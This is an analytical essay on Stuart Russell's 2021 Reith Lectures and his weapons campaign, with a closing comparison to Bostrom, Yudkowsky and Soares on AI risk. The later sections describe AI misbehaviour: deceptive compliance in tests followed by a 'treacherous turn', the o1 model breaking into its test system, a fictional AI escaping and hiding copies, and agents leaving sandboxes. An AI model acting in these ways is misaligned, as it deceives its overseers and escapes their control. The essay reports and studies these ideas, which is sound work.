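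Both men made concessions. Pinker agreed that a powerful optimiser with a single goal would be dangerous, and that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict the technology or learn to make it safe. This is a milder forecast than many readers of the book would guess. It also makes safety depend on people pointing out failures and others listening, and Russell accused Pinker of wanting the benefits of a safety culture without the complaints that produce it.

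Pinker and Russell still disagreed about how much to worry. Pinker distrusted calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm, because they can justify spending any amount on anything, even a defence against toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether Pinker would still dismiss the gerbils if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. The investment is a good reason to take AI more seriously than gerbils, but it does not show how much more seriously, and Russell offered no number.

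Russell and Pinker both appealed to nuclear power. Russell argued that disasters such as Chernobyl had deprived the world of its benefits. The net capacity added each year between 1991 and 2010 was about a tenth of the rate just before that accident. Pinker blamed exaggerated fear, which he said had kept countries from building plants that would have slowed climate change. Both explanations can be true, so the history supports warning people about real faults and wording the warnings carefully. LeCun now argues for careful wording, and told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone are frightening the public and harming their own industry.

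Dihal's main complaint was that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about algorithmic injustice. She thought global warming or a world war threatened the next generation more than superintelligence did. Zador had similarly called killer robots a distraction from more serious issues. Dihal noticed that Russell ends his chapter by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem. She agreed, with the emphasis on "a few", but Russell was asking the whole field to replace its standard model.

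Dihal gave no estimate of the risks she was comparing, and neither did Russell. Dihal's objection was strongest when the danger he described lay wholly in the future and money spent on it could not help anyone alive. The attack on Hugging Face has weakened her objection, because it harmed an existing company and keeping such agents inside their sandboxes is useful whether or not a superintelligence ever arrives. But better sandboxes will do little for someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm.

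## The BBC Reith Lectures of 2021

Two years after *Human Compatible* came out, the BBC gave Russell almost four hours of radio to explain AI to the general public. The Reith Lectures are named after John Reith, the BBC's first director-general. Nearly every year since 1948, the BBC has invited a prominent figure to give a series on a subject of public importance. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first series, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer spoke in 1953, and Stephen Hawking lectured on black holes in 2016. Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist invited, according to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021).

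The invitation is an honour, and the Bennett School lists the lectures beside the OBE Russell received the same year. The format also gives one person's view unusual weight, because the lecturer speaks alone and takes questions only at the end. Keith Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a conference paper on cyber warfare, complained that the BBC had made Russell the "de facto expert voice" on military AI. Russell welcomed the length of the lectures. In Prolific North's *BBC Reith Lectures on living alongside AI to come from Manchester*, he remarked that AI is everywhere in the media but there are few chances to explain it in depth.

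Russell called the series *Living with Artificial Intelligence* and gave each lecture in a different city. The broadcaster Anita Anand chaired them, and Radio 4 and the World Service aired them in December.

| Lecture | Recorded at | Radio 4 broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| The Biggest Event in Human History | Alan Turing Institute, London | 1 December 2021 |
| AI in Warfare | Whitworth Hall, Manchester | 8 December 2021 |
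| AI in the Economy | Edinburgh University | 15 December 2021 |
| AI: A Future for Humans | National Innovation Centre for Data, Newcastle | 22 December 2021 |

Weapons and jobs took up half the series. In *Human Compatible*, they had shared one of ten chapters with surveillance, blackmail and bias, while six chapters had covered loss of control and what to do about it. Russell condensed those six chapters into the first and last lectures. The lectures therefore gave much more attention than the book to harms that don't require superintelligence.

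### London

According to BBC Radio 4's programme notes, *The Biggest Event in Human History* takes its title from a claim about success in AI that Russell had published with Hawking. Much of the lecture was reassuring. Russell said that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI", and that it makes no sense to speak of a machine's IQ, since Google can't find its way out of a paper bag. The Herald's radio columnist found this consoling until Russell turned to Rutherford, Szilard and the nuclear chain reaction.

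Russell had been more alarming a month earlier in a Guardian interview, which the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted as *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*. He said AI experts were "spooked" by their own success and compared the advance of AI to the development of the atom bomb. The interview and the lecture are compatible, because a distant danger may still need long preparation. But someone who read only the interview would have thought the danger much closer than someone who heard only the lecture.

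As in the book, Russell said that AI could give everyone a respectable standard of living, which meant a roughly tenfold increase in world output, and that the danger was a badly chosen objective. Philip Ball's *How dangerous is AI?* (Prospect, 2021) quotes him as saying that by giving a superintelligent machine the wrong objective, "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose". He applied the idea to companies too, which some critics call profit-maximising algorithms. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he thought it silly to blame companies for following rules that people wrote, and wanted people to change the rules.

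Russell's main example of a wrong objective was again the news feed. The New Statesman's radio critic (2021) quoted his claim that social media algorithms "have more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". In the same passage, Russell again stated as fact his conjecture about how these algorithms affect users.

Russell was more careful in a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum shortly afterwards. Asked how AI drives polarisation, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the data to themselves. Even Facebook's oversight board could not see it. He called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive. He also supplied the long-term condition that the book had left out, describing an algorithm that treats each person as a history of perhaps a thousand items, clicked or not clicked. The lecture would have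 been more accurate with these qualifications.

Willard McCarty (2021) raised a more basic objection on the day of the broadcast, in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*. McCarty is an emeritus professor at King's College London who edits an online forum on computing in the humanities. Russell had said that AI borrowed a definition of human intelligence "widely accepted" in the 1950s. This was the book's definition, intelligence as success in getting what one wants. McCarty asked where it came from. He suspected that the borrowing had gone the other way, and that Russell was redefining people to fit machines. He thought accepting such a definition was a greater danger than any Russell had hinted at.

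McCarty was probably wrong about the order. The idea of a rational agent comes from economics and philosophy, as Russell told the World Economic Forum, and economists were using it before AI had a name. But their theory was about rational choice and was not meant to cover everything people mean by intelligence, so McCarty had a point when he asked who had accepted the definition.

### The campaign behind the Manchester lecture

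By the time Russell spoke about warfare, he had been campaigning for more than eight years against autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without human supervision. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his spring 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, traces his campaign to February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask for his support in banning killer robots. He suggested starting with a rule for computer scientists: "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

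Two years later he addressed diplomats in Geneva who were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or kill indiscriminately. They wanted to know what autonomy meant, and Russell explained it using a chess program. Its programmers write it and press the start button, but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen. An autonomous weapon chooses its targets in the same sense, without needing consciousness or malice.

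The diplomats also asked whether anyone could build such weapons. Arms control campaigners, including twenty winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, said they might be possible in 20 to 30 years. Russell's robotics colleagues told him it would take 18 months at most. Small drones could already fly in formation through narrow windows, and the software in self-driving cars could track people. He added that a weapon is in one respect easier to build than a self-driving car, which must avoid mistakes. A weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army because it can send three. If they fail independently, at least one will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

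Russell came to think that both sides of the debate over whether countries should want these weapons were arguing about the wrong thing. Campaigners warned that robots would shoot children playing with toy guns, while American and British delegates replied that machines would identify targets more accurately than soldiers. But accuracy matters less if armies use the weapons far more often, or if other people get hold of them. Russell pointed out that a drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill someone with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. None would need an operator to steer it. He called the result a cheap and selective weapon of mass destruction, because its owner could program it to kill, for example, every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60.

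Russell hoped this would appeal to governments' self-interest. He recalls that it made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. That July he helped launch an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed.

Newspapers were still illustrating the subject with Terminators, so Russell then made a film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), with the studio Space Digital and funding from the Future of Life Institute. In one half, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny killer drone to an applauding audience, a sales pitch that many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought was real. In the other, unknown attackers use the drones against members of the US Congress and students in several countries. Millions of people watched the film online, and picture editors gradually began to use stills from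 it in place of Terminators.

The Russian ambassador in Geneva asked angrily why the meeting was discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. According to Russell's essay, a Turkish company linked to the government had unveiled one, the Kargu, earlier that year. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary of the lecture, the company built it three weeks after the Russians dismissed the idea. In both accounts, the weapon existed decades earlier than the ambassador predicted.

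Russell was still speaking and writing about lethal autonomous weapons in 2021, the year of the lectures. He discussed drone swarms in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), and in August he called for a ban on such weapons in the Financial Times. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) announced that article and one other.

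### What he said about weapons

In Manchester, Russell argued that autonomous weapons already existed. "You can buy them today," he said, as quoted by Common Dreams (2022). "They are advertised on the web." One such weapon, the Kargu, is the size of a dinner plate and carries about a kilogram of explosive. Its maker advertised it as capable of "anti-personnel autonomous hits", with targets selected by image and face recognition, but has since changed its website to stress human control.

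He also recounted a conversation in which a US deputy secretary of defense told him that experts had found no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the software that becomes conscious and attacks humanity in the Terminator films. Russell did not have this worry, since his lecture concerned weapons that do exactly what their owners intend.

Russell was optimistic about a comprehensive ban, and cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. His favourite precedent was the ban on biological weapons. American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he was convinced they would make the country less safe. However, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Armies also have more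 use for small drones than they had for germs, which can infect their own soldiers.

The negotiations in Geneva remain stuck. About 30 countries supported a treaty when Russell wrote his essay, but the United States and Russia blocked any discussion of a binding one. American delegates even opposed defining autonomous weapons for the purpose of a ban. Britain had promised never to use such weapons, but Russell told a UK Parliament committee that the British government defined them so narrowly that it was giving up only weapons "that may never exist".

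At a meeting in Boston in late 2019, supporters and opponents of a ban considered a compromise that would outlaw only small weapons aimed at people. A precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams. The compromise would let great powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines but make it illegal to fill a container with killer drones. Russell thought the compromise was better than nothing, but feared it would make people accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Robert Trager proposed nonproliferation instead of a ban, arguing that major powers will not give up an important military technology. This fits Russell's worry about weapons reaching everybody, but it would be hard to enforce because the parts of a small drone are ordinary consumer goods.

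### The Libyan drone

In the lecture, Russell's strongest evidence that the danger had already arrived was the Kargu's use in Libya. The claim rests on a single paragraph by a United Nations panel of experts, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints. In March 2020, the Tripoli government's forces began an offensive against General Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators.

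The word "or" leaves it unclear which of these weapons made any particular attack. The sentence about programming describes what the drones could do, and the paragraph does not establish that they ever chose a human target unaided. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, treats the episode as a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that the weapons killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was similarly cautious.

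Russell wrote in his essay that Haftar's men were "autonomously" hunted down, but he added that word to the panel's own phrase. The panel's paragraph is evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode was probably present in a war by 2020, which is enough to answer the Russian ambassador, but not that a machine has already decided to kill someone in Libya.

### Was the lecture one-sided?

Scott thought the BBC had presented a campaigner as a neutral guide. The listing promised a discussion of AI in warfare, and in Prolific North's preview, Russell was to ask whether AI would reduce civilian deaths or make weapons deadlier. According to Scott, listeners instead heard a case against one kind of weapon and nothing about the uses he considered much more likely, such as supplying troops, maintaining vehicles and helping commanders sort through data. He noted that in 2005 only 11 per cent of American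 soldiers in Iraq were combat troops, so there is plenty of non-combat work for AI to do.

He also timed the broadcast and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, about 74 per cent of the programme. The ten questioners had just over seven minutes between them. An air commodore from the Ministry of Defence, the head of the AI laboratory at the ministry's research agency, and a director of Fujitsu's defence business took nearly five of those minutes. The defence side was hardly excluded, since it had about two thirds of the questioners' time, though that was a small share of the hour.

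Scott's complaint about the title is fair, but he seems wrong, going by the essay, to describe Russell as wanting to stop all research on military AI. In the essay, Russell accepts uses such as detecting surprise attacks and says that scientists owe something to those who risk their lives to protect them. Scott accepts that the Kargu had been used in Libya, yet a few pages later he suggests that Russell may be discussing a "currently non-existent threat". Scott wanted a debate among many kinds of expert, which a critic of the film had also asked for in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). The BBC provided some of this in Radio 4's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, a companion series whose episode on warfare included Ulrike Franke, a specialist in the future of war.

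### Edinburgh

The third lecture was about the old fear that machines will take people's jobs, which the economist John Maynard Keynes called technological unemployment in 1930. BBC Radio 4's notes to *AI in the economy* describe forecasts ranging from happy teamwork between people and machines to an economy that has no place for most people. Many economists had dismissed the fear because automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves customers with more money to spend and so creates jobs elsewhere. Russell accepted that this wealth effect exists, but he used the paintbrush example from his book to argue that it eventually runs out. He expected general-purpose AI to push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment".

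Russell gave the World Economic Forum a shorter version. He asked how many people would keep their jobs if technology could make a twin of every person on Earth, more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He thought the answer was zero. The example shows why the wealth effect might fail, since the twins could fill the new jobs as well as the old ones. But a single twin each would only double the supply of labour, so people could still find work if demand for labour more than doubled. Software fits the argument better than twins do, because a company can copy it as often as it likes.

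Russell also said that warehouse robots already bring shelves to a worker who picks out the goods, and that a robot able to do the picking would eliminate three or four million jobs at once, because the rest of the system is in place. Self-driving taxis, he said, might cost a quarter as much as ordinary ones, which would threaten the jobs of about 25 million drivers. He thought that machine vision could affect 500 million jobs in all, and language understanding another 500 million. These are round numbers from a conversation, and AI can affect a job without eliminating it. But language models have since acquired the second ability, so half of his estimate no longer concerns a hypothetical technology.

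Retraining everybody as a data scientist would not help, he said, because the world does not need 2.5 billion of them. As in the book, he looked instead to work in which people help one another, because they know what it is like to be human. Anyone who has hit a thumb with a hammer, lost a parent or come bottom of the class knows how it feels when it happens to someone else. He noted that such work is often badly paid. Parents might give a babysitter $5 an hour and some food, while an orthopaedic surgeon gets $5,000 an hour to mend a leg. Russell argued that this is because the surgeon knows how to do the job and the babysitter mostly does not. Research into human fulfilment, which he had called for in the book, would make care a skilled profession.

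That may be right, but surgeons also earn a lot because there are few of them. If millions of former drivers and clerks went into care, the extra competition could hold wages down even as the work improved. Russell seems to have recognized that his plan would come too late for many people. He said in Edinburgh that wealth percolates up and does not trickle down, and that he knew of no near-term solution "other than redistribution".

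At a dinner in Davos in 2015, Russell heard several Nobel laureates in economics call technological unemployment the world's biggest economic problem and then propose private unemployment insurance, which did not impress him. He later ran workshops that brought economists together with science fiction writers, hoping the writers would imagine a world worth living in and the economists would check whether anyone in it had a reason to go to work.

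### Newcastle

Russell returned to the problem of controlling AI in the last lecture. UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) gives its broadcast date and venue. He said that the European Union had asked him whether it could turn Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into real law, and that he had called them illogical and unworkable. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm. Russell explained to the World Economic Forum that a self-driving car that obeyed this law would never leave the garage, because nobody can guarantee safety on a motorway.

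Instead, he offered the three principles from his book, which call for machines that learn what people want. BBC Radio 4's notes to the lecture list menus, market research and democracy as existing practices that resemble this idea. A restaurant prints a menu because it doesn't know what its customers want, and an election is a way for a country to find out what its citizens want.

In the podcast, Russell gave an example of the caution he wanted from machines. A person sent to get coffee at an expensive Paris hotel will come back and ask whether the customer really wants to pay 13 euros for it. A machine unsure of its objective would do the same.

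As in the book, he expected businesses to follow the principles to avoid scandals and compensation claims. This time he put more weight on the opposing incentive to be first to market, and concluded that the industry needed codes of conduct. He still had no answer for machines that change what people want. If a news feed turns people into extremists, they do not resent it, because they think they were deluded before. A rule against altering preferences would not work either, since reading the Financial Times alters them. He told the podcast's hosts that nobody knows whether a machine should serve a person's present or future preferences, and asked moral philosophers for help.

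A questioner asked Russell whether every AI centre should have a resident philosopher or ethicist. Richard Fitton (2022) transcribed the exchange in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, written for an online health forum. Russell said yes, and that what works is a real conversation between designers and ethicists. But he wanted researchers to think of a good AI system as one that benefits people, just as a good doctor heals them, rather than get up in the morning resolved to listen to "those insufferable ethicists". This applies his complaint about the standard model to the AI profession, which he thinks treats safety as an outside restriction on its work.

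Even a machine that served people well could do harm. Russell recommended to the podcast's listeners E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), whose characters spend their lives at their screens and depend on a machine for everything. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years teaching the next generation how to run civilisation, or roughly ten years for each person who has ever lived. If machines ran it instead, people would lose the incentive to keep learning, and the knowledge could be lost if a single generation failed to learn it. An off switch would not protect against this, since nobody would dare to use it.

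### Reviews and campaigners

Reviews were favorable. The New Statesman's critic called the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying". The Church Times' critic, in *Radio review* (2021), took from the first lecture that a takeover was not imminent, but that social media already showed what single-minded pursuit of an objective could do. Ball, who attended that lecture for Prospect, dismissed Hawking's and Musk's warnings because neither was an expert in AI, and praised Russell for being neither a Pollyanna nor a Cassandra.

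Ball nevertheless doubted whether the goal made sense. He argued that no known mind is a set of separate abilities that an engineer could add or leave out, so a machine with all of ours might need feelings and perhaps consciousness as well. He also asked why anyone would want one machine to design bridges, cook dinner for a hundred and teach children to read, when separate tools would do. One reason, as developers have since shown, is that a single language model can handle thousands of tasks and is cheaper to build than thousands of separate programs. Whether a machine with all our abilities would need feelings remains an open question, although these models write and calculate well without any agreed sign of feeling.

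Anti-war campaigners and left-wing writers took a particular interest in the weapons lecture. The Salisbury group of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament linked to it the day after the broadcast, in a post titled *Reith Lecture* (2021). Yassamine Mather cited it in *Rise of the killer machines*, published in the left-wing Weekly Worker. The Common Dreams columnist, who had occupied Columbia University's physics building in 1972 to protest against the "automated battlefield" in Vietnam, used it to argue for a treaty. The column introduces the series as being about the future of artificial intelligence but discusses only weapons.

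## Russell's case compared with rationalist writing on AI risk

When Philip Ball praised Russell's first lecture, he contrasted it with the warnings of Hawking and Musk, neither of whom had worked out the argument in any detail. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had done so, and most of their case is in three texts: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher, not a LessWrong blogger, but he knew the rationalists well and borrowed some of Yudkowsky's ideas.

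### Bostrom's Superintelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A highly intelligent machine might have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. He adds Omohundro's claim of instrumental convergence, that machines with very different goals would still have reason to acquire resources. A machine built without special care would therefore probably have a goal that has no place for people, and would have a motive to take the resources they live on. Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

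Much of his alarm comes from speed. He writes the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the machine does nearly all the work on itself, the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If each gain also makes the next one proportionally easier, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*², and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, but a system on such a path could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone reacted.

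Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff improbable. His formula for the rate of improvement divides the effort put into improving a system by how hard the system is to improve. It can't be used to predict the speed of a takeoff, because nobody knows how hard further improvement would be near the human level. Russell also considered an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and he allowed that each round might bring smaller gains than the last until the process peters out.

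After a fast takeoff, one project might become what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single power able to decide everything important in the world. He discusses at length safeguards that would fail to prevent this. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. A machine with bad goals might behave well in every test to get released, then turn on people only when it could win. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it is a better answer to Pinker's faith in testing than Russell's story about the Pentium chip, which involved a faulty machine but no deception by it.

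Bostrom also came close to Russell's remedy. He imagines someone writing down a set of values, sealing the paper in an envelope, and giving a machine the goal of realising whatever the paper describes. The machine does not know what the values are, but it can form hypotheses about them, assign each a probability, and look for evidence. In Russell's version, a person's choices supply the evidence. The resemblance may help explain why Russell found his conversation with Bostrom in Germany so useful.

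Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence, but he did not ask for a ban. He also wanted societies to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. He compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", but warned in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points were "probably wrong".

### Yudkowsky's article in Time

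In an article published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky responded to the open letter, signed by Russell, that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful AI systems for six months. Yudkowsky said he respected the signatories but did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen". He thought survival was possible in principle, but that it would take careful preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of system from today's "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Without these, he argued, the machine would neither love nor hate people and would use their atoms for something else. He also argued that it would not stay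 confined to computers for long, since laboratories already produce proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them.

AI had taken more than sixty years to reach the abilities of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He also thought engineers could not learn from a failure with superhuman AI, as they usually do from failures, because it would kill everyone.

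He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowered as methods improved, and he wanted governments to track every sale of GPUs, the chips that train most AI. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike.

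After publication he added notes to answer people who thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He explained that he meant conventional attacks, carried out even if a nuclear-armed country threatened to retaliate, and named Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy.

Yudkowsky gave little explanation of why a machine would end up indifferent to people. He mostly reported that he and many other researchers expected it. He and Soares explained why two years later.

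### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's. The title leaves out the condition about methods and knowledge. In *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, the reviewer accepts the claim but adds "probably" before "dies".

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Developers choose a network and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers to improve the system's answers. Nobody writes the system's aims or can work them out from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as though it wants things. Their example is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and retrieve a secret file. A mistake by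 the testers had kept the server from starting. The model found another way into the testing system, started the server itself and got the file.

They then argue that the aims that emerge will not be the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate enough energy-rich food by making sweet things pleasant. People ended up wanting the sweetness and invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Nobody who knew only what evolution favoured could have predicted an artificial sweetener. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise acquire a preference for something that accompanied helpfulness during training and, once it had more options, satisfy that preference without involving people.

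The analogy with evolution is good evidence that a selection process can produce aims that differ from its target. It is weaker as a forecast about AI, because developers can retrain a system that behaves badly, whereas nobody inspected and corrected brains as they evolved. But developers can only correct behaviour they notice, and a machine planning a treacherous turn would show no bad behaviour beforehand.

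The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, hides copies of itself and eventually wipes out humanity. The last part argues for an international halt and for supervision of any collection of more than eight of the best 2024 GPUs.

### What they have in common

Russell shares much of this argument. He and Bostrom both build on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and all four writers rely on instrumental convergence. In Time, Yudkowsky compared a conflict with a superhuman machine to "Australopithecus trying to fight Homo sapiens", which makes the same point as Russell's gorilla problem. He also wrote, as Russell had in his book, that the danger does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

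Russell was drawing on rationalist writing well before *Human Compatible*. The 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook described Yudkowsky's idea of "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky had argued that designers should build in a desire not to harm people from the start, while recognising that their designs might be flawed and that the machine would change as it learned. The textbook introduced university students to this idea years before Russell began campaigning on AI risk. In January 2020, the blog Bayesian Investor remarked that Russell often sounded closer to Bostrom and MIRI than to mainstream AI.

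| | Russell (2019, 2021) | Bostrom (2014) | Yudkowsky (2023) | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | A fixed objective that people got wrong | A goal that leaves out human values | A machine that does not care about people | Aims that emerge in training and that nobody chose |
| Speed | Gradual, with warnings likely | Probably years at most, possibly days | Laboratories might cross the line without noticing | Disaster likely even if progress is slow |
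| Likelihood | No figure | A plausible default | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| Remedy | Rebuild AI on new foundations | Solve the control problem first | Stop large training runs everywhere | Stop by international agreement |
| Present-day examples | News feeds, bias, weapons, jobs | The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 | The race between Microsoft and Google | Odd behaviour by current models |
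| Intended reader | The public and AI researchers | Someone like the younger Bostrom | Readers of a news magazine | The general public |

### Where the aims come from

The most important difference is in the first row. Russell blames the standard model, which engineers adopted and can replace. If the trouble is that machines are certain about a wrong objective, a machine that knows it is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. *Human Compatible* therefore gives readers a research programme, in which AI researchers can keep working towards general-purpose AI as long as they change how they build it.

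Yudkowsky thinks Russell's proposal does not solve the hard part of the problem, getting an objective into the machine, even if that objective is only to serve preferences the machine does not yet know. Training gives engineers no reliable way to do this, because it selects behaviour that scores well, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. A system trained to help someone whose wishes are hidden might learn to care about those wishes or about signs of approval, and nobody could tell which during training.

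Bayesian Investor had raised a similar problem. The reviewer wrote that developers know how to give a system examples of correct answers or a number to increase, but that it was unclear how they could give it an aim that depends on ideas like "human" and "preference" before it had learned what these mean. Suppose a naive AI predicts that King Midas will be happier if everything he touches turns to gold. If engineers let that prediction become the AI's objective, it will resist learning that the king regrets his wish. The reviewer gave Russell's principles a 5 or 10 per cent chance of being a good solution but thought they deserved a fair amount of research.

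Language models have since solved part of this problem, because they learn what people mean by such words from ordinary text before anyone trains them to pursue a task. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander distinguishes two ways to succeed at alignment: building a *sovereign* AI, which is so good that nobody would ever want to stop it, or a *corrigible* AI, which may have serious flaws but lets people stop and reprogram it. Alexander thought nobody realistically expects to build a sovereign on the first try, or even the thousandth, so people need corrigible machines while they learn. Russell's machine is corrigible only until it has resolved its doubts, a problem known as fully updated deference. His hopeful message therefore depends on engineers getting the starting point roughly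 right, which Yudkowsky thinks they cannot do.

### Speed, odds and the case for a halt

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff. Russell's does not, and Bayesian Investor complained that he dismissed the possibility for suspicious-sounding reasons, perhaps because it was not mainstream enough. Critics accused Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming a fast takeoff too. Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, covers this dispute, and a reply called *Contra Collier on IABIED* maintains that their 2025 case does not need an intelligence explosion. Their Sable story deliberately uses a machine that cannot improve itself much until late in the plot. If the reply is right, Yudkowsky and Soares have moved closer to Russell on speed, and the remaining disagreement is over how hard it is to give a machine the right aims.

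Russell also told Pinker that he expected early warnings before a superintelligence arrives and thought people would act on them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any warning will be clear enough in time. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning of the kind Russell meant, and the letter that AI company employees signed the same month is some evidence that people respond. But the employees only requested tools to control the pace of research, and no restriction has followed from that request. Russell's guess of eighty years also now looks far too long.

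In *Human Compatible*, Russell rejected a ban partly because progress happens on whiteboards and nobody can forbid equations. Yudkowsky's answer is to regulate chips, which factories make and inspectors can count. This answers the objection only while the strongest systems need enormous numbers of chips. The low limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book shows that they have little trust in this lasting, and enforcing that limit would mean inspecting many ordinary companies and universities. Regulating chips also doesn't answer Russell's other objection, that trillions of dollars are at stake. Yudkowsky agreed with Russell that governments were unlikely to stop. He also did not believe in Russell's alternative of building better machines, so he wrote "I expect that we all die". Russell's language has become sharper since 2023, and he now spends more of his time on legal limits.

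### "Not sound weird"

Bostrom's scenarios include tiny factories that release nerve gas or mosquito-sized robots all over the globe at once, while Russell writes about a robot that books a hotel. The rationalists noticed the contrast, and Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist whose blog many of them read, wrote the fullest account of it in January 2020. Russell had quoted Alexander's joke about AI risk sceptics and believers.

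In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander treated *Human Compatible* partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth a book. *Superintelligence* had filled that role before, but it was six years old and its author was a philosopher, so Alexander thought Russell's book filled it better.

The book's contents impressed Alexander because Russell made AI risk "not sound weird". Bostrom had discussed outrageous possibilities simply because they might come true, such as an AI that freezes everyone so that it does not count as having killed them. Alexander could imagine his mother nodding along to Russell's book without being startled. Its index lists Slate Star Codex but not "singleton". The book still included strange material, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that "unhuman superminds" would fill cyberspace, but Alexander thought even that sounded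 normal.

Alexander thought Russell achieved this by starting from debates that readers already knew, about Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars. Russell traced these to machines that do what people tell them instead of what people want, and only then said that more powerful machines would have the same problem. Russell also defended a weaker claim than Bostrom's. He assumed only that machines would one day surpass people if technology kept advancing, and that this might be worth worrying about, without assuming a very fast takeoff or swarms of tiny robots. Alexander thought critics had to make strained arguments to deny this, and he enjoyed Russell's contempt for those who tried.

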